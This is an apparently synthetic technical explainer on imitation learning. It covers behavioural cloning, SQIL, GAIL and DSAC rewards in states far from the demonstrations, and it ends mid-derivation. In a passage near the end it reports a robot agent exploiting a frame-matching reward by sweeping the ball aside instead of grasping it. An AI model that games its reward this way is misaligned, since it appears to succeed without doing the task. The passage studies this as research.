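# Learned rewards for imitation agents in states far from the demonstrations

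## Imitation by reinforcement, and states the expert never visited

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recordings of an expert, without a programmed measure of success. Engineers use it where good behaviour is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The simplest approach copies the expert's actions. Another rewards the agent for resembling the expert, and the agent learns by trial and error how to earn more reward. This reward needs a value in every state the agent can reach, but the recordings cover only the states the expert visited.

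### The vocabulary, with a car on a track

In car racing, the *state* is the information relevant to what happens next, such as the car's position, heading and speed, or an image that shows them. An *action* is what the driver does at one instant, such as steering left or braking. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, for instance one point for every new stretch of track.

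The *return* is the total reward from a given moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by the *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.37 to the return if it is 100 steps ahead, and less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps ahead. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s. A car with accurate Q-values can drive by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

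A *demonstration* is one recorded lap, stored as a list of states and the expert's action in each. The states in the recordings, and those very close to them, make up the *demonstrated region*. A car standing sideways in the grass is in an *unseen state*.

### Behavioural cloning and distribution shift

Behavioural cloning uses the recorded laps to train a neural network to make the expert's action in each recorded state more probable. Formally, training minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The car does not drive during training.

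No network fits its examples perfectly. Suppose the car enters a bend slightly late. It is now a little wider than on any recorded lap, so the network's prediction is a little worse and the next mistake is likely to be larger. Soon the car is on the grass, where the network has no examples and its output is arbitrary. The difference between the states the agent meets and those in the demonstrations is called *distribution shift*, and the growth in mistakes that comes with it is called *compounding error*.

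*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how fast the damage can grow. If the network errs with probability ε at each step of a lap of H steps, and the car never recovers from an error, then the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summed over all t, the loss grows roughly as εH². With one error per thousand steps, a lap of 100 steps loses about 5 of them on average, and a lap of 200 steps loses about 19. If each error spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

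More recordings of the same kind do not always help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller for a kart-racing game on a human's laps. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were nearly identical and none of them contained a recovery. In a platform game, their cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the data contained no examples of what to do when pressed against an obstacle. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label each state it reaches with the right action, and retrains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds the kart stopped falling. DAgger requires the expert to be available throughout training.

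Behavioural cloning has since become the standard way to train robots, and its errors are now understood more precisely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) distinguishes discrete actions, such as board-game moves, from continuous ones, such as steering angles. With discrete actions, compounding error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, and a suitable training loss sometimes removes it. On some problems with continuous actions, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially, even if the system damps small disturbances by itself. Well-spread expert data prevents this, and more complex policies can avoid it, including those that output a "chunk" of several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and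 colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every large robot-training effort now uses chunks, and finds that reduced compounding error accounts for part of the benefit.

Chunks reduce the problem but don't supply the missing examples. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) compared cloned policies with a system that learns from its own attempts how to recover. On visual manipulation tasks, the cloned policies still performed worse, even with five to ten times more demonstrations.

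### How a reward can bring the car back

In states that no recording covers, a learner that clones the expert knows neither what the expert would do nor where its own actions would lead. It can learn where its actions lead from experience, without the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, a learner that knows how actions change the state can beat the worst-case H² growth, which no learner without that knowledge can do.

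Reinforcement learning gives the agent experience of states the expert never visited. The agent acts, observes the result, and adjusts its policy to earn a higher return, so the states it reaches by mistake become part of its training. In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) distinguish two incentives that a reward can create. The first is to act as the expert did in demonstrated states, and the second is to get back to those states from anywhere else. Behavioural cloning provides only the first.

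The test used a racing game, in which a cloned policy scored 698 points from the usual start, against the expert's 704. When the car instead started at 90 degrees to the track, a position that no demonstration contained, the cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45. An agent trained by reinforcement, with a constant reward for the expert's recorded steps and nothing for its own, learned to turn tightly through the grass and back onto the road. It scored 375 from the sideways start, where the expert scored 480. The reinforcement learner had an advantage, since it practised from the sideways start and the cloned policy had no practice at all. But the benefit of practice depended on the reward, since a third agent, which practised with a reward from a trained classifier, scored −97 from the sideways start and −66 from the usual one.

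The learner in these experiments builds on Q-learning, which rests on a consistency condition. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Training moves the two sides towards each other, one recorded transition at a time. If the only reward lies on the track, a state one step away acquires γ times the track's value, a state two steps away γ² times, and so on. This spreading matters most on a *zero-reward plateau*, a set of states in which every action earns the same reward. The reward there doesn't favour any action, so the car can be guided only by the value that has spread in from the edge.

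Q-learning is also *off-policy*, which means it can learn from transitions that another policy produced. The learner keeps past transitions in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. The expert's laps can go into the same buffer, which lets the agent learn that the track is valuable before it drives there.

Several imitation methods use a variant called soft Q-learning, from Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. It adds to each reward a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The factor α is the *temperature*. For a finite set of actions the equations become:

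V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Q(s, a) = r + γ V(s′), averaged over the possible next states

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

V is a softened maximum over the actions, and it approaches the ordinary maximum as α approaches zero. The temperature α sets how large a difference in Q-value must be to strongly affect the agent's choice. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and almost always at α = 0.1. If turning back towards the track is worth only 0.01 more than driving on, an agent at α = 1 turns back just 50.25% of the time. A reward far from the demonstrations can therefore favour the right action by too little to have much effect on the agent's behaviour.

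### Inferring the reward: occupancy and discriminators

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) describes the procedure as alternating between constructing a reward from the demonstrations, often by contrasting them with the agent's own attempts, and training the agent on that reward.

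Many rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, for instance, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) focuses on a subtler ambiguity. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Φ might measure closeness to the track, so that a car on the grass earns a small immediate reward for each step in the right direction. We cannot tell from expert laps whether the "true" reward contains such a term, but it could greatly affect how quickly a lost car learns.

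A more concrete target is *occupancy*, which is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Policies and achievable occupancies correspond one to one, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy has reproduced the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward amounts to matching occupancy. They also explained why exact matching is useless in practice. A finite set of recordings leaves most pairs with a count of zero, and an exact match would require the agent to avoid all of them just because they weren't recorded. The sideways car cannot match exactly whatever it does, because its starting state already has a count of zero.

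Their method, known as GAIL, relaxes the match by means of a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's. Let D be its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels.) The agent earns more for pairs that pass as the expert's, and the discriminator and the policy take turns to improve. If e is the expert's occupancy of a pair and p is the agent's, the best possible discriminator outputs D = e / (e + p), as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, set out. It follows that

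log D − log(1 − D) = log(e / p)

A pair that the expert visits three times as often as the agent has D = 0.75 and gets a reward of log 3, about 1.1. A pair that the agent visits more often than the expert does gets a negative reward. Fu and colleagues used this reward in AIRL. In GAIL, once the agent matches the expert, D settles at 0.5 everywhere and no usable reward remains for training another agent. AIRL addresses this by building the discriminator from a separate reward estimate and a shaping term of the Φ kind, so that the estimate can be used after training, even in an environment with different dynamics.

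In the original experiments, GAIL matched the expert on a simulated humanoid with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. GAIL has not done as well in every implementation. When Arulkumaran and Lillrank tuned both methods with equal effort in one code base, behavioural cloning scored about 1,006 on a simulated hopping robot and GAIL scored 13.

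### What the demonstrations leave open

The formula for the ideal discriminator also shows where the reward stops being informative. In an unseen state that the agent visits, e is zero, so the reward is minus infinity for every action the agent tries there, whether it leads back to the track or away from it. In a state that neither has visited, the ratio is zero over zero, which is undefined. Real discriminators output finite numbers in such states, but those numbers depend on how the neural network happens to extrapolate, and the recordings provide no evidence of whether they are right.

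This difficulty does not belong to discriminators alone. Imagine one reward that pays nothing anywhere on the grass and another that pays more the closer the car is to the track. With payments small enough to keep the expert's driving optimal, both fit every recorded lap equally well, but only one of them tells a stranded car which way to turn. Demonstrations contain no direct evidence about reward in the states they leave out, so every method has to assume something there. Three questions bring the assumption into the open:

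1. What reward does an unseen state earn? It may be a constant that the designer chose, or whatever a trained model outputs so far from its data.
2. Does that reward point back towards the demonstrated region? It does so only if actions that lead back earn more than actions that lead away. Otherwise the agent depends on value spreading out from the demonstrations, and discounting shrinks that value at every step.
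3. What does it cost in bias and stability? A reward can create incentives that nobody intended, such as a reason to end an episode early, and a reward that changes while the agent learns from it can keep training from settling.

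## Soft Q Imitation Learning: constant rewards and the discount rate

The agent that learned to steer back through the grass used Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL), which doesn't train a reward model. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's demonstrations and 0 for each step the agent takes itself, in any state. Every action in an unseen state therefore gets the same reward of 0, and only value that spreads from the demonstrated states can guide the agent back.

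### How SQIL trains

Reddy and colleagues made three changes to ordinary soft Q-learning:

1. Before training starts, the expert's transitions go into the replay buffer with a reward of 1. They stay there permanently, while the agent's old transitions may make way for new ones.
2. The agent acts, and each of its transitions goes into the buffer with a reward of 0.
3. Every training batch takes half its transitions from the expert and half from the agent.

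Training then shrinks the gap between the two sides of the consistency condition. For a set of transitions D that share a reward r, the average squared gap is

δ²(D, r) = average of (Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))²

and SQIL minimises

δ²(expert's transitions, 1) + λ δ²(agent's transitions, 0)

Here V is the softened maximum with the temperature fixed at 1, and λ is the weight on the agent's own transitions. Reddy and colleagues call λ = 1 a good default, but they used 0.01 for the racing game and 0.000001 for Lunar Lander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a target.

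If the car slides onto the grass and happens to roll back onto the track, the transition back earns 0, like all the agent's other transitions. But it ends in a state whose value the expert's transitions have already raised, so the right-hand side of the condition, 0 + γV(s′), is large. Training therefore raises the value of the action that brought the car back, and then the values of earlier steps.

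For continuous actions, Reddy and colleagues use the same labels in soft actor-critic, a relative of soft Q-learning that trains a separate network to choose the action. Much of SQIL's appeal is that anyone with a working off-policy learner can add it in a few lines of code.

### Where the 1 and the 0 come from

Reddy and colleagues derived the two constants from behavioural cloning. Under soft Q-learning's policy, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the cloning loss on an expert step is V(s) − Q(s, a). Minimising this loss makes the expert's action worth more than the alternatives in the same state. The loss does not constrain Q in unseen states or make the value of one state agree with the value of the next.

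Any Q-function implies a reward. Rearranging the consistency condition gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

A Q-function learned by behavioural cloning implies arbitrary rewards in states far from the demonstrations. *Regularised behavioural cloning*, which Reddy and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Bilal Piot and others, adds a penalty of λR² on every transition, both the expert's and the agent's, where R is the implied reward. The penalty reflects an assumption that rewards are rare. It also makes Q depend on where actions lead, because R includes the value of the next state.

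Substituting Q(s, a) = R + γV(s′) into the loss for one expert step gives

V(s) − γV(s′) − R + λR²

and completing the square turns the last two terms into

λ(R − 1/(2λ))² − 1/(4λ)

The cloning term moves the target for the implied reward on demonstration transitions from 0 to 1/(2λ). The agent's own transitions have no cloning term, so their target stays at 0. When λ = ½, the two targets are 1 and 0, the same labels SQIL uses.

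The remaining term is V(s) − γV(s′), summed along each recorded episode. The derivation then sets γ = 1, so each intermediate state's value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the values of the first and last states. The last is an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and its value is zero. With γ = 1, regularised behavioural cloning is therefore SQIL plus a penalty on the value of the starting state.

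With γ below 1, the cancellation is incomplete. The remainder is the starting state's value plus (1 − γ) times the sum of the values of the later states in the recording. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 recorded steps, those later states have a combined weight of about 10, against 1 for the starting state. The derivation explains where the constants come from, but the equivalence does not hold at the discount rates people normally use. Setting γ = 1 restores the equivalence but removes the one factor that makes distance matter, because a reward is then worth the same however late it arrives.

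### A corridor of zeros

Discounting reduces the value that spreads to states farther from the demonstrations. For example, suppose the demonstrated region lies at one end of a corridor. An agent earns 0 for each step in the corridor and 1 at every step once it reaches the region. At γ = 0.99, the region is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so a state d steps away is worth 100 × 0.99^d. Moving one step closer raises the value by 0.99^(d−1).

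| Distance | Value at γ = 0.9 | Gain from one step closer | Value at γ = 0.99 | Gain from one step closer | Value at γ = 0.999 | Gain from one step closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 3.5 | 0.39 | 90 | 0.91 | 990 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 37 | 0.37 | 905 | 0.91 |
| 500 steps | about 10⁻²² | about 10⁻²³ | 0.7 | 0.007 | 606 | 0.61 |

At γ = 0.9 the region has a value of only 10, and its influence has practically vanished by 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 its influence is still clear at 100 steps but very weak at 500. Raising γ to 0.999 restores most of it, but also makes the values and the damage from errors ten times larger. An error of fixed size in every update can accumulate to as much as 1/(1 − γ) times that size, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times at γ = 0.999.

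All these figures apply once learning has finished. An agent that starts far down the corridor faces two separate problems, and a better discount rate helps with only one.

Value moves backwards along transitions in the buffer, so it cannot reach the start this way until the buffer contains an unbroken chain of transitions from the start to the demonstrated region, even with γ very close to 1. Until then the agent wanders. In a corridor closed behind it, a random walker needs about d² steps on average to get d steps away, which is 100 steps for a distance of 10 and 250,000 for 500. A neural network can help by giving a high value to an unvisited state that resembles a demonstrated one, but the resemblance may be misleading. Starting some episodes inside the demonstrated region also helps, because the chain then grows outwards from the data.

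Once the chain exists, the difference in value between a good action and a bad one may still be smaller than the error in the agent's estimates. A 1% error in a value of 100 is 1, which is more than any of the gains in the table at γ = 0.99. Errors that neighbouring states share cancel out when the agent compares actions, so it can tolerate some inaccuracy, but at 500 steps it has to resolve differences of less than 0.01.

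van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the faint signal on its own. Their task was a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends. They updated every state and action in every sweep, so no link was ever missing. A learner that stored each state's values separately did well at every discount rate. A learner whose features lumped neighbouring states together failed below a certain discount rate, and the coarser the features, the higher that threshold was.

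Van Seijen and colleagues proposed that low discount rates cause trouble because they make the differences between actions much larger in some states than in others. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, one step closer is worth about 138 times as much at a distance of 10 as at a distance of 500. A network that shares its parameters among all states can reduce its total error most by fitting the large differences, and it can lose the small ones as a result. The trouble is not simply that the differences are too small, because multiplying all rewards by 100, which made the differences 100 times larger, hardly changed the results.

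To fix this, they train the network on the logarithm of the value. The logarithm of 100 × 0.99^d is linear in d, so each step closer adds about 0.01 at any distance. This let them use much lower discount rates than before. However, the mapping has a cut-off, which the designer must set according to how many steps away the furthest useful reward is. The logarithm also distorts averages when outcomes are random, so the method needs a correction for this.

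For a soft agent, the absolute size of the differences matters because the entropy bonus competes with the reward. With two actions and a temperature of 1, an agent that moves at random earns a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, at every step, which adds up to 69 at γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the region from 37 steps away is also worth about 69, and from further away it is worth less. The best soft policy mixes the two actions but favours moving towards the region, and this preference fades quickly with distance. Far down the corridor, the advantage of being one step closer is multiplied by about 0.87 for each step further away, instead of 0.99, because a nearly indifferent agent takes a very long route. Multiplying the rewards by 100, which made no difference to van Seijen and colleagues' learner, would help this agent a great deal because it has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature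 by 100.

### Tests from shifted starts

SQIL's best-known success is the racing result described earlier, in which it scored 375 from the sideways start. From that start, the cloned policy (−45) and GAIL (−97), whose reward came from the trained classifier, both scored lower than an agent that chose its actions at random (−21).

GAIL's score is poor evidence about how a discriminator's reward behaves on the grass, because GAIL also failed from the usual start. Reddy and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images. Both GAIL and SQIL used the same underlying Q-learning algorithm, so the reward is the likely cause of the gap between them. But we can't predict how a working discriminator would perform from a sideways start using results from one that never learned to recognise good driving.

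Lunar Lander is a fairer comparison in this respect because every trained method handled the usual starting position. The agent receives a short list of numbers instead of an image. Reddy and colleagues provided 100 recorded landings, then moved the start to a position that didn't appear in any of those recordings. They also tested versions of SQIL with parts removed.

| Method | Success from the usual start | Success from the shifted start |
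|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| SQIL | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SQIL without the agent's own transitions | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| SQIL with transitions from a random policy | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Regularised behavioural cloning | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Expert | 0.89 | 0.93 |

When the agent was trained without its own transitions, it did about as badly as a random policy, which scored 0.10. The expert's recordings alone didn't teach it how to return to the demonstrated states. With γ = 0, value can't spread from one state to another, yet the agent still scored 0.41. Giving its own behaviour a reward of 0 was apparently enough to steer it towards actions that resembled the expert's. The rise from 0.41 to 0.89 when value could spread is the best evidence in these tests that spreading it improves performance.

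When a random policy collected the transitions, success dropped to 0.47. This fits the problem of missing links, since a random policy keeps visiting the same states instead of getting closer to the demonstrations as an improving policy does. Regularised behavioural cloning reached 0.66. On paper it differs from SQIL only by the penalty on the starting state's value, so that penalty evidently matters.

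The gap between SQIL and GAIL is harder to interpret. On Lunar Lander, GAIL used trust region policy optimisation, which learns from fresh experience instead of a replay buffer, so the two methods differed in more than their rewards. An older variant of GAIL scored 0.98 from the shifted start, well above SQIL. Its reward was always negative, which encouraged the agent to end the episode quickly, and landing ends the episode. Reddy and colleagues regard that variant's success as an accident of the task. The table also shows each method's best run of 100 consecutive episodes during training, which favours methods that peak and then decline.

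Both games put the agent fairly close to the demonstrated region. The racing car could return with one tight turn, and neither test varied the distance. The scores show that zero reward outside the data can be enough to bring the agent back, but not how far from the data this holds.

A more recent test suggests that the limit comes early. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared ten methods on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with varied starting conditions and 2 to 25 demonstrations per task. SQIL succeeded 14.4% of the time on average. The best baseline, a cloned policy also trained on demonstrations of other tasks, reached 40.7%. Liu and Zhang's own method, which adds a reward for moving closer to expert states, reached 81.2%. They attribute SQIL's result to its extremely sparse reward.

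SQIL did much better on one task, a maze, where it succeeded 51.5% of the time. The layout of the maze never changed, so wherever the agent started, it could reach a place the expert had been. In most of the other tasks, the objects, the table or the robot's arm began in new positions. No sequence of actions moves a table back to where it stood in the recordings, so the demonstrated region is effectively infinitely far away. Reddy and colleagues had argued that SQIL can cope with unreachable demonstrations because it replays the expert's transitions. Replay teaches the agent that the recorded states are valuable, but this helps in other states only if the network generalises from the recorded states to similar ones, and these results suggest that it often does not.

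Liu and Zhang also ran tests with 200 demonstrations, but for SQIL they varied only the object's starting position, because the method did poorly under larger variations even with plentiful data. SQIL used soft actor-critic, while the other methods that learned from practice used a different algorithm, so the reward may not account for the whole difference in their results.

### A reward that fades as the agent improves

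SQIL gives a transition a reward of 1 if it came from the expert and 0 if it came from the agent. As the agent learns to drive like the expert, it fills the buffer with expert-like transitions that have a reward of 0. The same action in the same state then appears with both rewards, and Q-learning averages them.

Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, gives the average. With e and p standing, as before, for how often the expert and the agent visit a state-action pair, half-and-half batches with λ = 1 produce an effective reward of

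e / (e + p)

This effective reward is 1 for a pair that only the expert visits, 0.5 for a pair that both visit equally often, and 0.25 for one that the agent visits three times as often. It equals the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator, so SQIL in effect computes a discriminator by averaging labels instead of training one. Two later methods, DSAC and DSQIL, train the discriminator explicitly and use it in place of the constant reward. The effective reward is 0 in every unseen state, so it is as flat there as log(e / p), although it stays bounded.

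The fading also weakens the incentive to move toward the demonstrations from far away. When the agent matches the expert, the value of the demonstrated region in the corridor falls from 100 to 50, and every value along the corridor also halves. At 500 steps away, the gain from moving one step closer drops from 0.007 to about 0.003. A smaller λ prevents most of this, since the effective reward for an agent that matches the expert is 1/(1 + λ). With the λ of 0.01 that Reddy and colleagues used for the racing game, the reward falls only to 0.99.

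Without the half-and-half batches, the expert's share of the data would shrink as the buffer filled, and the reward would decay towards zero. Even with them, Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping training early, when the squared gap in the consistency condition reaches its minimum. They found that the decay did no harm under this rule, which does not require knowing the true score. However, the rule is a weak safeguard for distant starts. If nothing in the buffer links the far end of the corridor to the demonstrations, the values there can satisfy the condition without containing any information about the way back, so the gap can be small before the agent has learned to return.

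### A guarantee for a reward that stays fixed

Reddy and colleagues did not prove that SQIL learns to match the expert's behaviour, even with unlimited data. Ciosek proved a similar result for a closely related method, which gives a reward of 1 when the agent's state and action match a recorded pair and 0 otherwise. An agent that copies the expert on a recorded stretch receives 1 at every step, so its reward does not decline. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this fixed reward without a discriminator.

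The result assumes that the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. It also assumes that, under both the expert's policy and the policy the agent learns, every state can be reached from every other and the visits do not fall into a fixed cycle. The analysis covers a finite number of states |S| and measures success by average reward per step, with no discounting.

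Let τ be the expert's *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps it takes for the expert's starting point to stop mattering. If the recordings contain at least

max(800 |S|, 450 log(2/δ)) × τ³ / η²

steps, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's long-run distribution over state-action pairs lies within η of the expert's. The distance is *total variation*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any set of pairs. The agent also comes within η of the expert's average score on any task reward between 0 and 1, including the true one that nobody wrote down.

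The proof first shows that, with enough data, the recordings cover nearly everything the expert does, so the expert would earn close to 1 per step under the artificial reward. An agent that maximises this reward earns at least as much. Because the expert is deterministic, earning 1 in a state means doing what the expert would do there. An agent that earns 1 almost all the time therefore acts as the expert would for long unbroken stretches, and over a stretch much longer than τ, the distribution of its states approaches the expert's.

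Ciosek notes that the expert must be deterministic. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Both choices earn a reward of 1, so an agent that always goes left is optimal even though it does not reproduce the expert's behavior. No fixed reward can prevent this, because every problem with a fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

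With 100 states, a mixing time of 10 steps, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 8 billion recorded steps. It matters because it shows that a constant reward is a sound objective in principle, given enough data.

The guarantee does not cover learning speed. It concerns the policy that maximises the reward and assumes that the learning algorithm finds that policy. Because it averages over an endless run, an agent that spends its first 500 or 5 million steps reaching the data has the same long-run average as one that began there. The zero-reward plateau remains, and the theorem does not rule out an agent taking impractically long to cross it.

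Ciosek's experiments avoid the plateau by changing the reward. In continuous tasks an agent almost never repeats a recorded pair exactly, so a reward that required an exact match would almost always be zero. The experiments instead used 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest recorded pair. This reward rises as the agent approaches the data, at least in the coordinates used to measure distance, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it did about as well as the best alternatives, which included GAIL and SQIL. A run of 500,000 steps on the simulated hopper took 99 minutes, compared with 95 for SQIL and 214 for GAIL. The results support rewards based on distance more directly than they support the binary reward in the theorem.

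### Choosing the discount rate

The corridor example suggests setting γ as close to 1 as training allows. However, imitation experiments have found good reasons to use lower values, and some support values so low that an agent far from the demonstrations would get no useful learning signal.

In the largest study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with GAIL-style discriminators on ten simulated control tasks. The discount rate was among the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 did well on every task. These agents began from each task's ordinary starting states. At γ = 0.97, the demonstrated region in the corridor is worth 33, a state 100 steps away is worth 1.6, and a state 500 steps away is worth less than 0.00001. A discount rate that performs well on standard tests can therefore be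 useless when an agent starts far from the demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues also tried replaying the expert's transitions alongside the agent's, as SQIL does, and found very minor gains. On the simulated humanoid, replaying even one expert transition for every 256 of the agent's hurt performance significantly. They suspect that replaying expert transitions mainly helps when reward is sparse, and a discriminator's reward is not sparse. SQIL replays one expert transition for each of the agent's, and it could not work without the expert transitions because only they have positive rewards.

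*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) gives a different argument for a lower γ. It proves that the number of policies that can be optimal for some reward grows with γ. A method that infers a reward from few demonstrations therefore has more ways to fit them by accident when γ is high. But lowering γ also introduces error, because the learner plans over a shorter horizon than the true task has. The paper's bound on the learner's loss adds these two effects, so the best γ should lie below the true one.

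The bound is too loose to help choose γ. If the true γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, yet lowering γ to 0.9 already adds 90 to the bound. In experiments on four small grid-based tasks with a true γ of 0.99, the best γ was below 0.99 for every amount of data. It was high when data were very scarce, fell with a moderate amount, and then rose again with more. Xu and colleagues attribute the high values with very scarce data to the need to extrapolate. When most states are unseen, a long horizon lets the learner work out what to do in them from the few states it knows. An agent far from its demonstrations also has to extrapolate from the few states it knows.

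They recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, which means learning from 80% of the expert's data and checking the resulting policy on the other 20%. In their tests this found values nearly as good as the best available. But the held-out data also come from the expert. For the racing car they would consist of more states on the track, and a policy that predicts the expert's steering there may not bring the car back from the grass.

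Lowering γ can also break a method designed for a high one. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studies agents that cannot practise and learn only from a fixed set of recordings, a few by the expert and many by worse policies. In two existing methods, every reduction of γ below 0.99 made the simulated hopper perform worse. Theory predicts a benefit, because such an agent has an imperfect estimate of where its actions lead, and a lower γ shortens the planning horizon, which limits how far the errors accumulate.

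Ahn and colleagues traced this to the discriminator. The methods are meant to match the expert's discounted occupancy, in which a visit at step t counts for γ^t, but their discriminator is trained on recordings in which every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9, the fiftieth step should have a weight of 0.005 but gets 1. The mismatch is negligible when γ is near 1. Ahn and colleagues corrected it by changing how the method samples initial states. With γ tuned, the corrected method outperformed earlier methods that rely on explicit penalties.

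A fixed γ may not be the best choice. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, trained simulated robot arms from video, with a reward for frames that looked like the expert's. In one task, the robot had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. With γ at 0.99, it learned to sweep the ball aside and move its empty gripper to the basket. Most of the later frames still resembled the expert's, and the rewards for them outweighed the incentive to learn the grasp.

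Their solution starts with a low discount rate and raises it as the agent masters more of the demonstration. If the agent can follow the first k steps, γ = 0.2^(1/k), which gives 0.85 for k = 10, 0.98 for k = 100 and 0.99 for k = 160. The schedule consistently beat fixed rates of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99.

The schedule works because Liu and colleagues have a reward in every state, so an agent with a low γ can still learn from nearby rewards. With SQIL's constant rewards, only the discounted value of reaching the demonstrated region guides an agent outside it, and a low γ at the start of training would remove that guidance. At γ = 0.85, a state 100 steps from the region has a value of less than one millionth.

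## DSAC and DSQIL: a discriminator in place of the constant

SQIL's constant rewards give an agent far from the demonstrations no direction until value has spread to it from them. In *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards*, Nishio, Kuyoshi and colleagues (2020) try to fix this. They point out that almost every reward around such an agent is zero, and that the discount rate strongly affects how far value spreads. Their method, Discriminator Soft Actor Critic (DSAC), replaces the constant with a learned reward that is meant to be higher for behaviour close to the demonstrations, even in unseen states.

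### How DSAC computes its reward

DSAC trains its discriminator D(s, a) by minimising

−(average of log D over the expert's pairs) − (average of log(1 − D) over the agent's pairs)

The reward is the formula that Fu and colleagues used in AIRL:

R(s, a) = log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a))

This quantity is the *log-odds*, or logit, of the discriminator's estimate. It is 0 when D = 0.5, about 2 when D = 0.88 and about −4.6 when D = 0.01. DSAC uses a plain classifier, without the separate reward estimate that AIRL builds into its discriminator.

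The agent learns with soft actor-critic. As in SQIL, it trains on equal numbers of expert and agent transitions, and it minimises

λ_E δ²(expert's transitions, R + b) + λ_A δ²(agent's transitions, R)

where δ² is the average squared gap in the consistency condition, λ_E and λ_A are weights, and b is a fixed bonus for the expert's transitions. SQIL's two rewards for the same action in the same state differ by 1, and DSAC's differ only by b.

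### Approximations in the derivation

Nishio and colleagues derive this objective as Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL, by adding a penalty to the behavioural cloning loss. SQIL's penalty pulls the reward implied by the Q-function towards 0, and DSAC's pulls it towards R. With temperature α, the cloning loss on an expert step is (V(s) − Q(s, a))/α. Completing the square moves the target on expert transitions from R to R + b, where

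b = 1/(2αλ_E)

This step is exact and leaves the term (V(s) − γV(s′))/α for each expert transition. Reddy and colleagues removed most of that term by setting γ = 1. Nishio and colleagues keep γ below 1 and remove the term in two other steps, both of which are approximations.

The derivation first replaces V(s) − γV(s′) with the expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy. The two are equal if the value estimates satisfy the consistency condition and s′ follows from the policy's own action. But during training the estimates do not yet satisfy that condition, and in the demonstrations s′ follows from the expert's action. The discriminator that supplies the reward has its own parameters, so the reward then drops out of the gradient and only the entropy remains.

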